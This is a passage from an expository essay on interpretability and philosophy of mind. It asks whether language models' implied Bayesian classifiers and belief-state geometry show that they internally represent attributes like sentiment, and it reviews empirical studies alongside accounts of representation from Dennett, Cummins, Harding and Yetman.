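| Chat | Maths, from RewardBench | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Maths | New pairs from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths, from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

The explicit models did better on chat, but paraphrasing lowered both kinds' scores by roughly 6.5 points, and translation into French lowered the explicit models' scores more. On these figures, implicit models aren't obviously more sensitive to rewording. Razin and colleagues would answer that the new chat pairs are also largely familiar content in new words, which could explain why the implicit models started lower. The maths results support them more clearly. On a second collection of maths problems, which they class as a change of wording, the implicit models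 fell almost to chance and the explicit ones didn't.

When the subject changed, the implicit models often did better than the explicit models, sometimes by a wide margin. Razin and colleagues have not settled why, but this result rules out the simple explanation that explicit models learn meaning while implicit models learn only words.

### Recognising a route without finding one

Implicit models may do badly because they must learn to write good responses as well as judge them. Razin and colleagues tested this idea with Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network of points that visit each point exactly once. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is hard in general.

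Each prompt described a network of ten points. The preferred response listed the points in an order that made a valid route, and the rejected response in an order that didn't. The implicit models picked the valid route in 99.3% of the test pairs, slightly more than the explicit models' 98.0%. But when Razin and colleagues had the implicit models write one route for each network, none was valid, even for networks in the training data. One attempt per network can't rule out rare successes, but the models were still far better at picking valid routes than at writing them.

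Their proof shows how this is possible. For example, a model might write a correct response once in a billion attempts. If we make every correct response ten times as probable relative to the incorrect ones, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1, the log-ratio of the new model to the original separates correct from incorrect responses perfectly. But the new model still writes a correct response at most ten times in a billion attempts. By Bayes' rule, the new model is the original conditioned on the response being preferred, where people are ten times as likely to prefer a correct response as an incorrect one.

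A model that can write text with an attribute has an implied classifier for that attribute, but a model may have an excellent implied classifier and still be unable to write such text.

### Asking for the label

We can also compare the implied classifier with the model's direct answer. Min and colleagues did this on eleven datasets with GPT-2, which is now an old model. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-2 sorted questions into ten topics with 20.7% accuracy when it scored the labels directly and 48.7% with the Bayes method, which scores the question after each label. The two methods must therefore have given different labels to at least 28% of the questions. On another dataset, where the task is to sort questions by the type of answer they need, the direct method was more accurate (38.7% to 30.5%). With 16 labelled examples, the best version of the Bayes method was 3.1 points more accurate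 on average than the best direct version.

If both methods faithfully used the same internal estimate of the topic, they would usually choose the same topic. Disagreement is more likely if they depend on different information, so it is evidence against a single shared concept, but weaker evidence if something else could have caused it. Correcting for how probable each label was on its own, as with the movie reviews, raised direct accuracy on the ten topics from 20.7% to 35.3%. That correction adds no information about the question, so some of the original disagreement came from GPT-2's general tendency to favour certain label words. The remaining 13-point gap is better evidence of a real difference, though it could also arise in the output.

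### Probabilities that models state

Newer models can state probabilities in words, so we can also check whether those probabilities are consistent. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models about future events whose probabilities constrain each other. For example, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% on a review site than to score at least 90%. When each question had its own chat, almost every combination of model and rule had violations in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions were in one chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

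Filbry and colleagues attribute the inconsistency between chats to the "absence of a persistent common representation". That is plausible, but random variation in the answers could cause some violations even if every chat drew on the same estimate. Consistency is easier within a chat because the model can use its earlier answers to make later ones fit.

They also had models play Twenty Questions, guessing an animal from yes-or-no answers. They asked the model to rate how well each animal fitted all the answers so far, and compared this with the result of applying Bayes' rule to its ratings for the individual answers. The two soon diverged without written reasoning, but Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions when it reasoned in writing. In a second task, about invented proteins, the prompt supplied all the necessary probabilities, and reasoning models calculated the posterior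 almost exactly by writing out Bayes' rule and doing the arithmetic. This shows that models can do the calculation in writing, but not that the probabilities a model assigns to text and the ones it states come from the same internal feature.

### Knowing a fact when asked about it

Models also recognise facts they can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease". They then asked the models either to name the cure or to say whether a given substance was the cure. Every model learned to recognise the right answers before it could supply them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly.

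GPT 5.4 shows the same gap with real facts. It was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. When asked whether a proposed score was correct, it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning didn't close the gap.

A single store of knowledge could produce this result, so it is not necessarily evidence for two. Suppose that, for both recognition and recall, a model uses the same memory, which ranks the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time. If there are twenty wrong answers and the comparisons are independent, the right answer beats all of them only 12% of the time. The model would look good at recognition but poor at recall.

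The models' behavior after the facts changed is harder to explain this way. Davidson and colleagues retrained the models with a new answer to each question. The models then gave the new answer when asked the question, but when asked to check an answer, they confirmed both the new one and the old one. A single record of the current answer wouldn't produce that pattern. A disease could have two cures, but only one song can hold a given chart position in a given week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were better at rejecting other songs from the top ten than songs that had held the position a week earlier or later.

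### Why agreement is weaker evidence

If two classifiers are each right about 95% of reviews, they must agree on at least 90% of them, even if one counts favourable words and the other analyses whole sentences. Agreement on ordinary texts therefore adds little evidence of a shared concept beyond what their accuracy already provides. Agreement on mistakes, or on reviews whose individual words suggest the wrong label, is more informative. But two separate mechanisms could still have learned the same mistakes from the same training data.

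Imran and colleagues suggest also running their test of the log-odds formula on untrained networks, which would show how much agreement to expect without training. Without that baseline, it's hard to say how much of the correlation they found is due to what the models learned.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) examines two versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights after seeing a user's earlier choices. One learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, the other from the user's true choices. Both passed the same consistency checks. Reordering the evidence made no significant difference to either, and both got worse when much of the evidence was random. But the first matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the second only 69%.

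The second model's activations gave a less accurate estimate of the user's preferences than the first model's. But when Tsvilodub and colleagues decoded that estimate and applied the standard rule for choosing a flight, they found that it contained more information than the model's own recommendations used. Judging the second model by its behaviour alone could therefore make its idea of what the user wanted seem poorer than it was.

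## When would training make a model track the attribute?

Training rewards a model for tracking the sentiment of a review when the sentiment affects the next word and the input doesn't already supply it. GeDi's guide model receives the label along with the text, so it gets little of this reward. An ordinary language model reads reviews without labels, so it predicts better if it can infer the sentiment from the first few words.

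### Supplied labels and inferred ones

A model trained on labelled reviews learns p(next word | prefix, a), where the prefix is the text so far. Because the input includes a, the best prediction doesn't depend on p(a | prefix).

The model needs activations that carry the supplied label to the places where it predicts words. These give it an internal feature for the label, which is different from a feature that detects sentiment in the text. A researcher could tell them apart by putting the "positive" code in front of a hostile review. The label feature would be high and the sentiment feature low. The two features agree on correctly labelled reviews, so a probe trained only on those could be tracking either one.

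Real labels seldom specify every attribute that would help predict the text. CTRL's Reviews code gives the source of a text but not whether the customer was satisfied, so CTRL has to infer that from the words. A "positive" label covers both mild approval and raves, so the model has to infer how strong the sentiment is. If training drops the label at random, as Ho and Salimans did with images, the same network has to predict some texts with the label and some without it.

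### Reading the posterior off a prediction

Without a label, the probability of the next word is a total over the attributes the text might have:

p(next | prefix) = Σ p(a | prefix) · p(next | prefix, a)

This is a weighted average of the predictions for each label, and the weights are the posterior. In the word-list example, with the two labels equally likely at the start, it gives these predictions:

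| Text so far | Posterior for positive | Next word "good" | Next word "bad" | Next word "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| good | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| good film good | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The calculation also works in reverse. If an accurate model gives "good" a probability of 0.28, the weight w on the positive list must satisfy 0.3w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.28, so w is 0.9. The probability of "film" can't be used to find w, because it is 0.6 under both labels and so is 0.6 whatever w is.

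A model that ignored the prefix would predict 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60 every time. After "good film good", ignoring the prefix would lower its average log-probability for the next word by about 0.03. This loss is small, but training works by reducing such losses. An attribute that hardly affects wording would provide an even weaker training signal.

A network with an ordinary output layer scores a token y as f(x) · g(y), where f(x) comes from the last layer, so the log-odds of "good" against "bad" as the next word are f(x) · (g(good) − g(bad)). In an accurate model of the toy reviews, these log-odds are 0 when the posterior is 0.5, 0.51 when it is 0.75 and 0.85 when it is 0.9. The last layer's activations must therefore rise with the posterior along the direction g(good) − g(bad), however the earlier layers work. This is the best argument for expecting an internal feature, but unlike Bayes' rule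 it requires the model to predict well.

In real text, the same direction would also vary with many things other than sentiment. For example, "good" is more likely than "bad" before "morning". With more than two possible attributes, one word's probability doesn't determine the posterior, so we need several words whose probabilities vary with the attributes in different ways.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) formalized that requirement as a "diversity condition" in *I Predict Therefore I Am*. They assume that hidden concepts c generate the text and that training has reached the best possible predictor. Under the diversity condition, f(x) is approximately a fixed linear transformation of the list of log-posteriors, log p(c | x). The approximation improves as the text and the next word together leave less doubt about c. In the toy example, "good film good" followed by "film" still leaves a doubt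 of 0.1. They also assume that the next word is independent of the earlier words once c is known, so c has to include everything in the prefix that helps predict the next word, grammar as well as sentiment.

### Rereading instead of remembering

The argument about the last layer applies only where the next word depends on the attribute. Suppose we change the toy language so that every second word is "film". Just before each "film", the correct prediction is the same for all reviews, so the last layer could be the same for all of them. To predict the word after "film", the model needs the posterior again. A recurrent network, which passes a fixed-size state from one word to the next, must keep the posterior in that state. A transformer can instead use attention to recompute it from the earlier words.

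A vector is a belief state if someone could use it, without the original text, to sample the rest of the text with the right probabilities. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this point by showing that a model can predict every next token perfectly even though the vector entering its output layer is not a belief state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary training doesn't push transformers to compress the past into a summary, because they can look up past tokens. The paper adds a second objective, in which a small network must predict the transformer's next last-layer activations from the current ones and the next token. A model that meets both objectives perfectly must have a belief state at every step.

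A network that can reread the earlier words still has to compute the posterior, even though it does not need to store it between steps. When the next word depends on sentiment, the network has to combine the evidence from those earlier words before it outputs a prediction.

A model may also fail to learn what good prediction requires. Hu and colleagues trained models on "star graphs", in which several paths lead out from one starting point. The model sees a list of links, the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. Only the first step is hard, because every later point has a single onward link. Ordinary transformers learned to follow links but chose the first step at random, so with five paths they succeeded at most one time in five. Transformers can represent the solution, and a better first step would have reduced their loss, but they didn't learn it. Hu and colleagues'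 model, which also learns to predict the token just before a given ending, solved all three kinds of graph they tried.

### What a predictor needs from the past

A summary of the past is a predictive sufficient statistic if it predicts the next token as well as the whole past does:

p(next | prefix) = p(next | s(prefix))

For the toy reviews, the number of "good"s minus the number of "bad"s is enough to predict what comes next. The posterior, which can be calculated from that difference, is also enough. Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) reasoned in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* that a perfect predictor's activations must contain a predictive sufficient statistic, and used this to work out what to look for in transformers trained on artificial data.

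But the full prefix is also a predictive sufficient statistic, so a model could satisfy the definition by memorising it. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in a transformer trained on sequences of random numbers. From the activations at the tenth number, a probe could recover that number perfectly. It could recover the first nine only roughly, but their summary statistics well.

One of their experiments used a hidden Markov model with four states and 64 tokens. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. They trained a three-layer transformer on the tokens alone, then trained a linear probe on its activations to predict the posterior over the next hidden state. The probe was 90.8% accurate. A probe on the same activations was only 59.8% accurate for a related target, the state in the single most likely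 sequence of states.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because the second target depends on the whole sequence, including tokens the transformer had not yet read. Accuracy on the second target rose to 80.8% when the activations came from one token later.

In another experiment, each sequence consisted of points scattered in one of 784 possible rectangles. The transformer was given only the points and had to predict the next one. A probe identified the rectangle 99.5% of the time after 50 points and 87.3% of the time after 20. With rectangles of uneven widths, which are harder to tell apart, these figures fell to 88.5% and 66%.

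### The shape of a posterior

With three hidden states, a posterior is three numbers that sum to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For some processes, the points it can reach form a fractal. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used this fractal as a test because a network would be unlikely to produce it by accident. They call the posterior over the hidden states the "belief state". The belief state determines the probabilities of future token sequences of any length, not just the next token, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains.

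The experiment used a small transformer trained on Mess3, a process with three states and three tokens. A linear map from the model's 64 last-layer activations to the triangle of posteriors over those states reproduced the fractal, including on inputs not used to fit the map. The pattern emerged gradually during training. Shuffling the posteriors across inputs made the fitted points collapse to the middle of the triangle.

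In Mess3, though, the next-token probabilities have the same shape as the posterior, so this result doesn't show that the network tracks anything more than its next prediction. The paper's second process can distinguish tracking the posterior from tracking only the next prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but the model still needs the first bit to predict the third, just as it still needs the sentiment of a review after the word "film".

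An observer of this process can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between these belief states with the distances between the corresponding points in the activations and found an R² of 0.95, where R² is the share of the variation that the fit accounts for, with a maximum of 1. When they used distances between next-token predictions instead of belief states, R² was 0.31.

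This geometry appeared only when they concatenated the activations of all the layers, not in any single layer, so it is weaker evidence for a single internal feature than the Mess3 result. They suggest that the network can drop distinctions before the output if those distinctions don't affect the next token. They also cite a transformer with hand-set weights that predicts this process perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. So perfect prediction doesn't require a linear representation, and only experiments can show whether training produces one. They didn't test whether the network updates its belief states by anything like Bayes' rule.

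### From toy processes to language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same thing in six open language models with up to 9 billion parameters, without training them further. They gave each model 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model, such as "F Q V F Q", and recorded its activations as it predicted the next letter. They designed 30 of the 40 processes they used for the study, so those are unlikely to have been in the models' training data.

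Predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. On the last 5,000 letters, linear probes recovered the posterior over the hidden states with peak R² values of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. For two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered the posterior better than is possible from the correct next-letter probabilities alone. When Balcells and colleagues shifted the activations toward a different posterior, the models' predictions shifted to match it.

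Their controls also give a reason for caution. They fed the models letters that were independent of the past or depended only on the previous letter, and trained probes to recover the posterior that the full process would assign to the last 20 letters. The probes still did surprisingly well for three of the four families. Some of a high R² therefore reflects how much information about recent letters a linear probe can extract from thousands of activations. The real sequences usually scored higher, and the size of the gap correlated with what theory predicts.

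In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid an attribute in English prose, which is closer to reviews than strings of three letters are. The text came from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. As it generated each token, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. This produced 400,000 short documents that read more or less like ordinary web text. Jerpelea then trained a new model of 110 million parameters on them, without giving it any information about the eight directions.

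An ideal observer with full access to the writing model and the rules of the ring could identify the active direction 76.2% of the time. A linear probe on the new model's activations identified it 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The probe's R² against the ideal observer's posterior was 0.49.

A second model learned from text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. It had an R² of 0.41 on the ring documents, so most of the first model's success came from recognising how each direction affects the words. Jerpelea attributes the remaining gap to the first model also having learned which directions follow which. The gap disappeared in the part of each document before the first change, where knowing the ring doesn't help, which supports this explanation.

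This is good evidence that training on unlabelled prose can make a model track a hidden attribute, even one that only slightly affects each word. The tracking was far from perfect, as we'd expect if the model had many other things to predict.

Ordinary text has many attributes at once. Ten attributes with two values each have 1,024 combinations, so a single posterior over all of them would be unwieldy. Jerpelea reports that *Transformers learn factored representations* found a separate belief state for each of several hidden processes, in nearly independent parts of the activations. It is less clear whether the same happens for natural attributes. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained language model for groups of features shaped like posteriors, and both prediction and intervention supported that reading for one group. The paper calls the question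 open for attributes such as the mode of discourse or the syntactic role of a word.

### Where Bayes' rule stops fitting

Many researchers have used this reasoning to explain in-context learning, the ability of language models to learn a task from examples in the prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) proposed that the model infers a hidden concept shared by the examples, and showed that in-context learning occurs when the training text is a mixture of hidden Markov models.

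The mixture formula gives the best prediction for text that comes from the same mixture as the training data. Training barely constrains what the model does on other text. Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues gave small transformers prompts from outside the training mixture and found that their predictions departed from Bayes' rule in two ways (*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour in Compositional Tasks*, 2025).

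The transformers were less prone than Bayes' rule to settle on a single component of the mixture. In the toy example, after a long run of "good"s, Bayes' rule takes its prediction almost entirely from the positive list. A model that behaved like these transformers would give the negative list more weight than Bayes' rule does. That can help if neither list fits the text, and GeDi's rescaling by length has a similar effect.

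The transformers could also combine rules in new ways where the posterior is undefined. Suppose positive reviews never contained "bad" and negative ones never contained "good". A review with both words would have zero probability under each label, so Bayes' rule would give 0/0. A transformer still outputs a prediction, and Ujváry and colleagues found that this prediction could be sensible. They conclude that no form of Bayesian inference based only on the training data can explain all of this behaviour.

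These results are not evidence against internal features in general. A network could have a feature that rises with words that favour the attribute and never gets as close to certainty as Bayes' rule would. But the results mean that a researcher who looks for the exact posterior in unfamiliar text may be looking for the wrong quantity.

### Do capable agents contain world models?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that seems to settle a similar question for agents. In the paper, an agent is a policy, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A world model is an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

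They show how to extract these probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp 70% of the time. The agent must either raise its left arm and then see the lamp light at most k times in ten presses, or raise its right arm and then see it light more than k times. For k = 6, the first option succeeds with probability 0.35, so the best agent raises its right arm. For k = 7, it succeeds with probability 0.62, so the best agent raises its left arm. We can infer from this switch, without looking inside the agent, that the lamp lights about 70% of the time.

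Real agents make mistakes, and the theorem allows for them. Suppose that for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A procedure can recover a probability of 0.5 to within 0.1 from the choices of an agent that does at least half as well as possible on goals of up to 101 steps. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error shrank as the goals got longer, at the rate the theorem suggests, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover anything from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals one step ahead.

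In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't fully observe their surroundings, provided δ is below one half. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough for agents that don't randomise.

Saying that an agent "contains" a world model is a substantial claim here, because Richens and colleagues' procedure recovers the model from the agent's choices alone, and the result has to match the real environment. Other theorems can assign beliefs to almost any behaviour, and could fit a world model even to an agent that acts at random. Similarly, an implied classifier that is accurate on new reviews is more informative than one for "Type 7" and "Type 8".

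Richens and colleagues make clear that they recover the world model from the agent's policy, not its activations, and they don't show that the agent uses the model to plan. Their result doesn't mean that the agent has an internal state that represents the world, because a giant table of the agent's choices would also pass their test.

The gap is clear in one case from Cifuentes's paper, where every state of the environment looks the same to the agent. The theorem still holds, because for the goals in the proof it is optimal to choose the first action carefully and then move at random. The probabilities affect only that first choice. After that, the agent doesn't need to track where it is, and it can reach its goal without registering that it has done so.

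The theorem also concerns fixed facts, such as how often the lamp lights, which an agent can store in its parameters. The mixture formula is more useful for an attribute that changes from one text to the next, because it shows where in a text an accurate prediction has to vary with the posterior.

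## What would count as representing the attribute?

Training can make a network's activations vary with the sentiment of a text. Whether the network then represents sentiment depends on what representation requires, which philosophers disagree about. On some views, reliable behaviour is enough, so an implied classifier might count as representing sentiment without any internal feature.

### The queen that comes out early

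The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent who believed it could usually count on chasing the queen around the board, but nothing stored in the rival program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, quotes the story and describes several ways a program could come to play like this.

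The program may simply create the goal while it runs. A rule to bring out the highest-rated piece doesn't mention the queen, but early in a game it would produce the goal of bringing out the queen. That goal would appear in the program's memory during the game but not in its code.

In the more interesting cases, the goal of bringing the queen out early doesn't exist anywhere in the program. The program might consider its weakest pieces first, turn to stronger ones only when it finds no acceptable move, and score moves partly by how aggressive they are. Few opening moves by weak pieces are aggressive, so the search often gets as far as the queen. Or the program might be bad at controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit by forcing the queen out to protect the knights. Cummins remarks that in that case, bringing the queen out early is really the opponent's goal.

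Cummins compares this last case to directions such as "two lefts and a right". They determine where a house is, but someone has to follow them, on the street or on a map, to find it. Similarly, the model's parameters, the prior and the choice of labels determine an implied classifier's verdict on a review, but the verdict need not exist anywhere until someone runs the model under each label and compares the totals.

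### Explicit, implicit and tacit

*On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) collects Dennett's definitions of several ways a system can represent information. A system represents information explicitly if it contains a physical structure that has an interpretation, in a place that matters to how the system works, and a mechanism that reads it. Information is implicit if it follows logically from what is explicit, and potentially explicit if the system could derive it. Information is tacit if it is neither stored nor implied by anything stored but still helps explain what the system does. A pocket calculator, for instance, follows the rules of arithmetic without consulting a statement of them. Dennett admitted that he defined "tacit" only loosely, by giving examples.

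For the toy review "good film good", if we count the two word lists as explicit, the posterior of 0.90 is implicit in them, given equal priors, because we can derive it from them using Bayes' rule. This is the most literal sense in which the classifier is implied. The posterior is potentially explicit only if the system can do the derivation itself. Bayes' rule is no reason to think that a conditional language model can, since each run outputs probabilities under only one label.

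Tacit representation fits general facts about reviews rather than a verdict on the review being read. Chandler suggests that a system tacitly believes in the conditions its behaviour relies on to work properly, provided that nothing inside the system checks for them. (Planets don't tacitly believe Kepler's laws, because their motion has no function that could fail.) A model trained to write favourable reviews relies on such reviews containing "good" more often than hostile ones do, so on this definition it might tacitly believe that they do. This is a fact about reviews in general, which fixed parameters can store.

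Dennett's example has the same limit. "Get the queen out early" applies in every game, whereas the position on the board keeps changing. Cummins points out that the program does represent the position explicitly.

### A state with a job

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from the activations. Harding splits a network at some layer, so that the part before it turns a text into activations and the part after it turns the activations into an output. The pattern of activations across a task's inputs represents a property if it meets three criteria:

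- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Information here means mutual information, which is how much knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. If half of all reviews are positive, the uncertainty about sentiment is 1 bit. If knowing the activations always makes one of the two labels 90% likely, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the activations carry 0.53 bits of information about sentiment.

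A state carries no information about a property if it never varies or if it varies independently of that property. The network's feature for the supplied label therefore does not represent the property, because it is high in one run and low in the other regardless of the review's content.

In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman proposes that an internal state represents a feature of the world or the text if four conditions hold: the state carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it.

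Yetman illustrates these conditions with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the streets, which its owner exploits when navigating with the map but not when using it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink to its owner, because the owner does nothing that depends on which ink the factory had.

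Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, so meeting them might show that a network represents sentiment for the purpose of predicting the next word. Yetman considers this too narrow, because a map of Toronto should help explain journeys between any two points in the city.

Yetman offers the four conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary, so a system that failed them might still represent something. Harding's three conditions are also worded as jointly sufficient, but Harding calls them building blocks for a theory and warns philosophers against treating them as necessary and sufficient. Harding allows that researchers doing practical work on language models could treat them as roughly both.

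### Room for error

Suppose a feature is high for favourable reviews, and a reviewer writes, "What a wonderful way to lose three hours." If the feature is high for this review too and the model predicts praise, we can explain the bad prediction by saying that the network processed a hostile review as a favourable one. Harding defines a representation as incorrect if, when the rest of the network uses it as usual, it leads the network to treat the input as having a property the input lacks. This usually hurts performance, but not always.

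Now suppose a probe classifies the same review as positive while the model correctly predicts complaints. Only the probe has made a mistake. We can tell these two cases apart only if we require that the feature can mislead the model.

The requirement also separates representations from correlations. Egan writes in *How to Think about Mental Content* that, on the received view, mental representations differ from tree rings and smoke because they can misrepresent. A tree's rings correlate with its age, but someone who gets the age wrong has miscounted them. Egan adds that a bare mapping between states and objects is easy to find.

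Yetman doesn't include the possibility of misrepresentation as a criterion for representation. Someone who holds an accurate map upside down will reliably get lost, and a driver who never leaves the highways can rely on a map that is right only about them. The accuracy of a representation therefore doesn't explain success or failure by itself. This is a good objection to one motive for the criterion, but the criterion requires only that error be possible. The highway map meets it because it is wrong about the side streets and would mislead a driver who turned into one.

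An implied classifier can be wrong, for example by giving the sarcastic review a posterior of 0.9 for "positive". This misleads only the person who reads the posterior. The posterior can't have affected the conditional model's word probabilities, because it was calculated from them afterwards.

### The missing state

Harding's criteria and Yetman's conditions both apply to an internal state, and Bayes' rule doesn't identify one. We can't check whether a state carries information or misleads the network until someone specifies the state. The implied classifier therefore doesn't meet these definitions, though a sentiment feature found in the model might.

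A recent definition of a world model makes the need for an internal state explicit. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require that

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

Here w is the state of the world, such as a customer with an opinion, and α is the process that turns it into an input, such as writing a review. The function f₁ is the network's computation up to some layer, and g extracts a description of the world from that layer's activations. That description must match φ(w), a simple description of the world, such as the sentiment a human reader would assign. The function g must also be simple, because a complicated g could compute the sentiment itself.

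An example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons predicted sentiment as well as the best methods of the time. In this case g just reads off that neuron's activation.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately define "world model" so that accurate behaviour alone doesn't qualify. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. Richens and colleagues recover a "world model" from an agent's choices, but what they recover needn't meet this definition.

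They also call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input gives the same result. In the toy reviews, with equal priors, the log-odds of "positive" are the number of "good"s minus the number of "bad"s, times log 3. If a network receives each review as a list of word counts, the log-odds are already a linear function of its input, so recovering them with a linear function of the activations wouldn't show that the network had learned anything.

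Whether a state is internal depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. GeDi's program calculates a posterior from the guide model's two runs and uses it to steer GPT2-XL. If we treat the program and both models as one system, the posterior is a stored number inside it. This number carries information about sentiment, affects the choice of words, and steers the text the wrong way when it is wrong, so it meets all three of Harding's criteria. The combined system therefore represents sentiment. But the number is in the program's memory, and we don't know of any state in the guide model that plays the same role.

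### Standards for belief

Belief might be a more demanding standard than representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four requirements for an internal state that marks claims as true or false to count as belief-like. Accuracy means the state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Coherence means it is consistent with logic and probability and stays the same across rewordings of a claim. Uniformity means one decoding method works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Use means the model relies on the state to determine its output, as one relies on a belief.

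They present these as requirements, but a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. They chose uniformity partly for practical reasons, since a model could track truth piecemeal, which researchers would find hard to decode. They consider Harding's third criterion redundant for their purposes, because any state that marks claims as true or false can mark one wrongly.

No single requirement is enough to show that a model represents an attribute. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined a probe that seemed to detect truth. Its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences. Many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, also coincide with truth in the well-settled facts researchers can use for testing.

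Suppose we treat the implied classifier's posterior as the candidate state and test it against the requirements. It can be accurate, as when Taddy's inverted models separated low ratings from higher ones about 90% of the time. It is partly coherent, since the posteriors for the labels always sum to 1, although Razin and colleagues' implicit reward models failed badly on rewordings. It is uniform because the same formula applies to films and restaurants. But the sum of 1 and the single formula come from Bayes' rule, so the analyst would get them from any model, even an untrained one. The posterior fails the requirement of use because the conditional model doesn't use it to produce words.

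Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. Decision theorists, for instance, have long derived people's beliefs from their choices. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models because researchers can inspect every activation, while the models' behaviour provides little evidence. The second reason has weakened since 2024, because models that carry out long tasks as agents give an interpreter much more behaviour to study.

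### Is reliable behaviour enough?

On a dispositional account, believing that a review is favourable just means being disposed to act accordingly, for example by expecting more praise and answering "yes" when asked whether the reviewer liked the film. Dennett's interpretationism is closely related. *True Believers* (1981) describes a strategy for predicting what a system will do: treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs and desires. On Dennett's view, a system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail this way is a believer in the fullest sense.

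Dennett argues that this describes a real pattern, one that exists whether or not anyone notices it. He imagines Martian physicists who can predict every particle on Wall Street, including each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. If they don't also see the broker as someone with beliefs and desires, they will miss that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market.

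The argument also has force for language models. Two networks might both continue favourable reviews with praise, summarise them as favourable and give them high ratings, even though one has a single sentiment feature and the other handles sentiment in a dozen disconnected pieces. A researcher who insisted on finding the same feature in both would miss the real pattern of behaviour they share.

But under interpretationism, a system doesn't have beliefs just because someone can describe it that way. Dennett gives the example of a lectern that "believes" it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description perfectly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that already. The bare implied classifier has nearly the same problem. If we say that a model takes a review to be positive because its posterior is 0.9, the claim predicts nothing beyond the number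 we have just calculated. The claim becomes useful when it predicts something further, such as a high rating or a favourable summary from the same model when the prompt doesn't give the sentiment.

When those behaviours conflict, as when GPT-2 sorted at least 28% of questions differently depending on the method, an interpretationist may have no clear answer. Dennett accepts this, and holds that there may be no further fact about what a person believes when the strategy fails to settle it.

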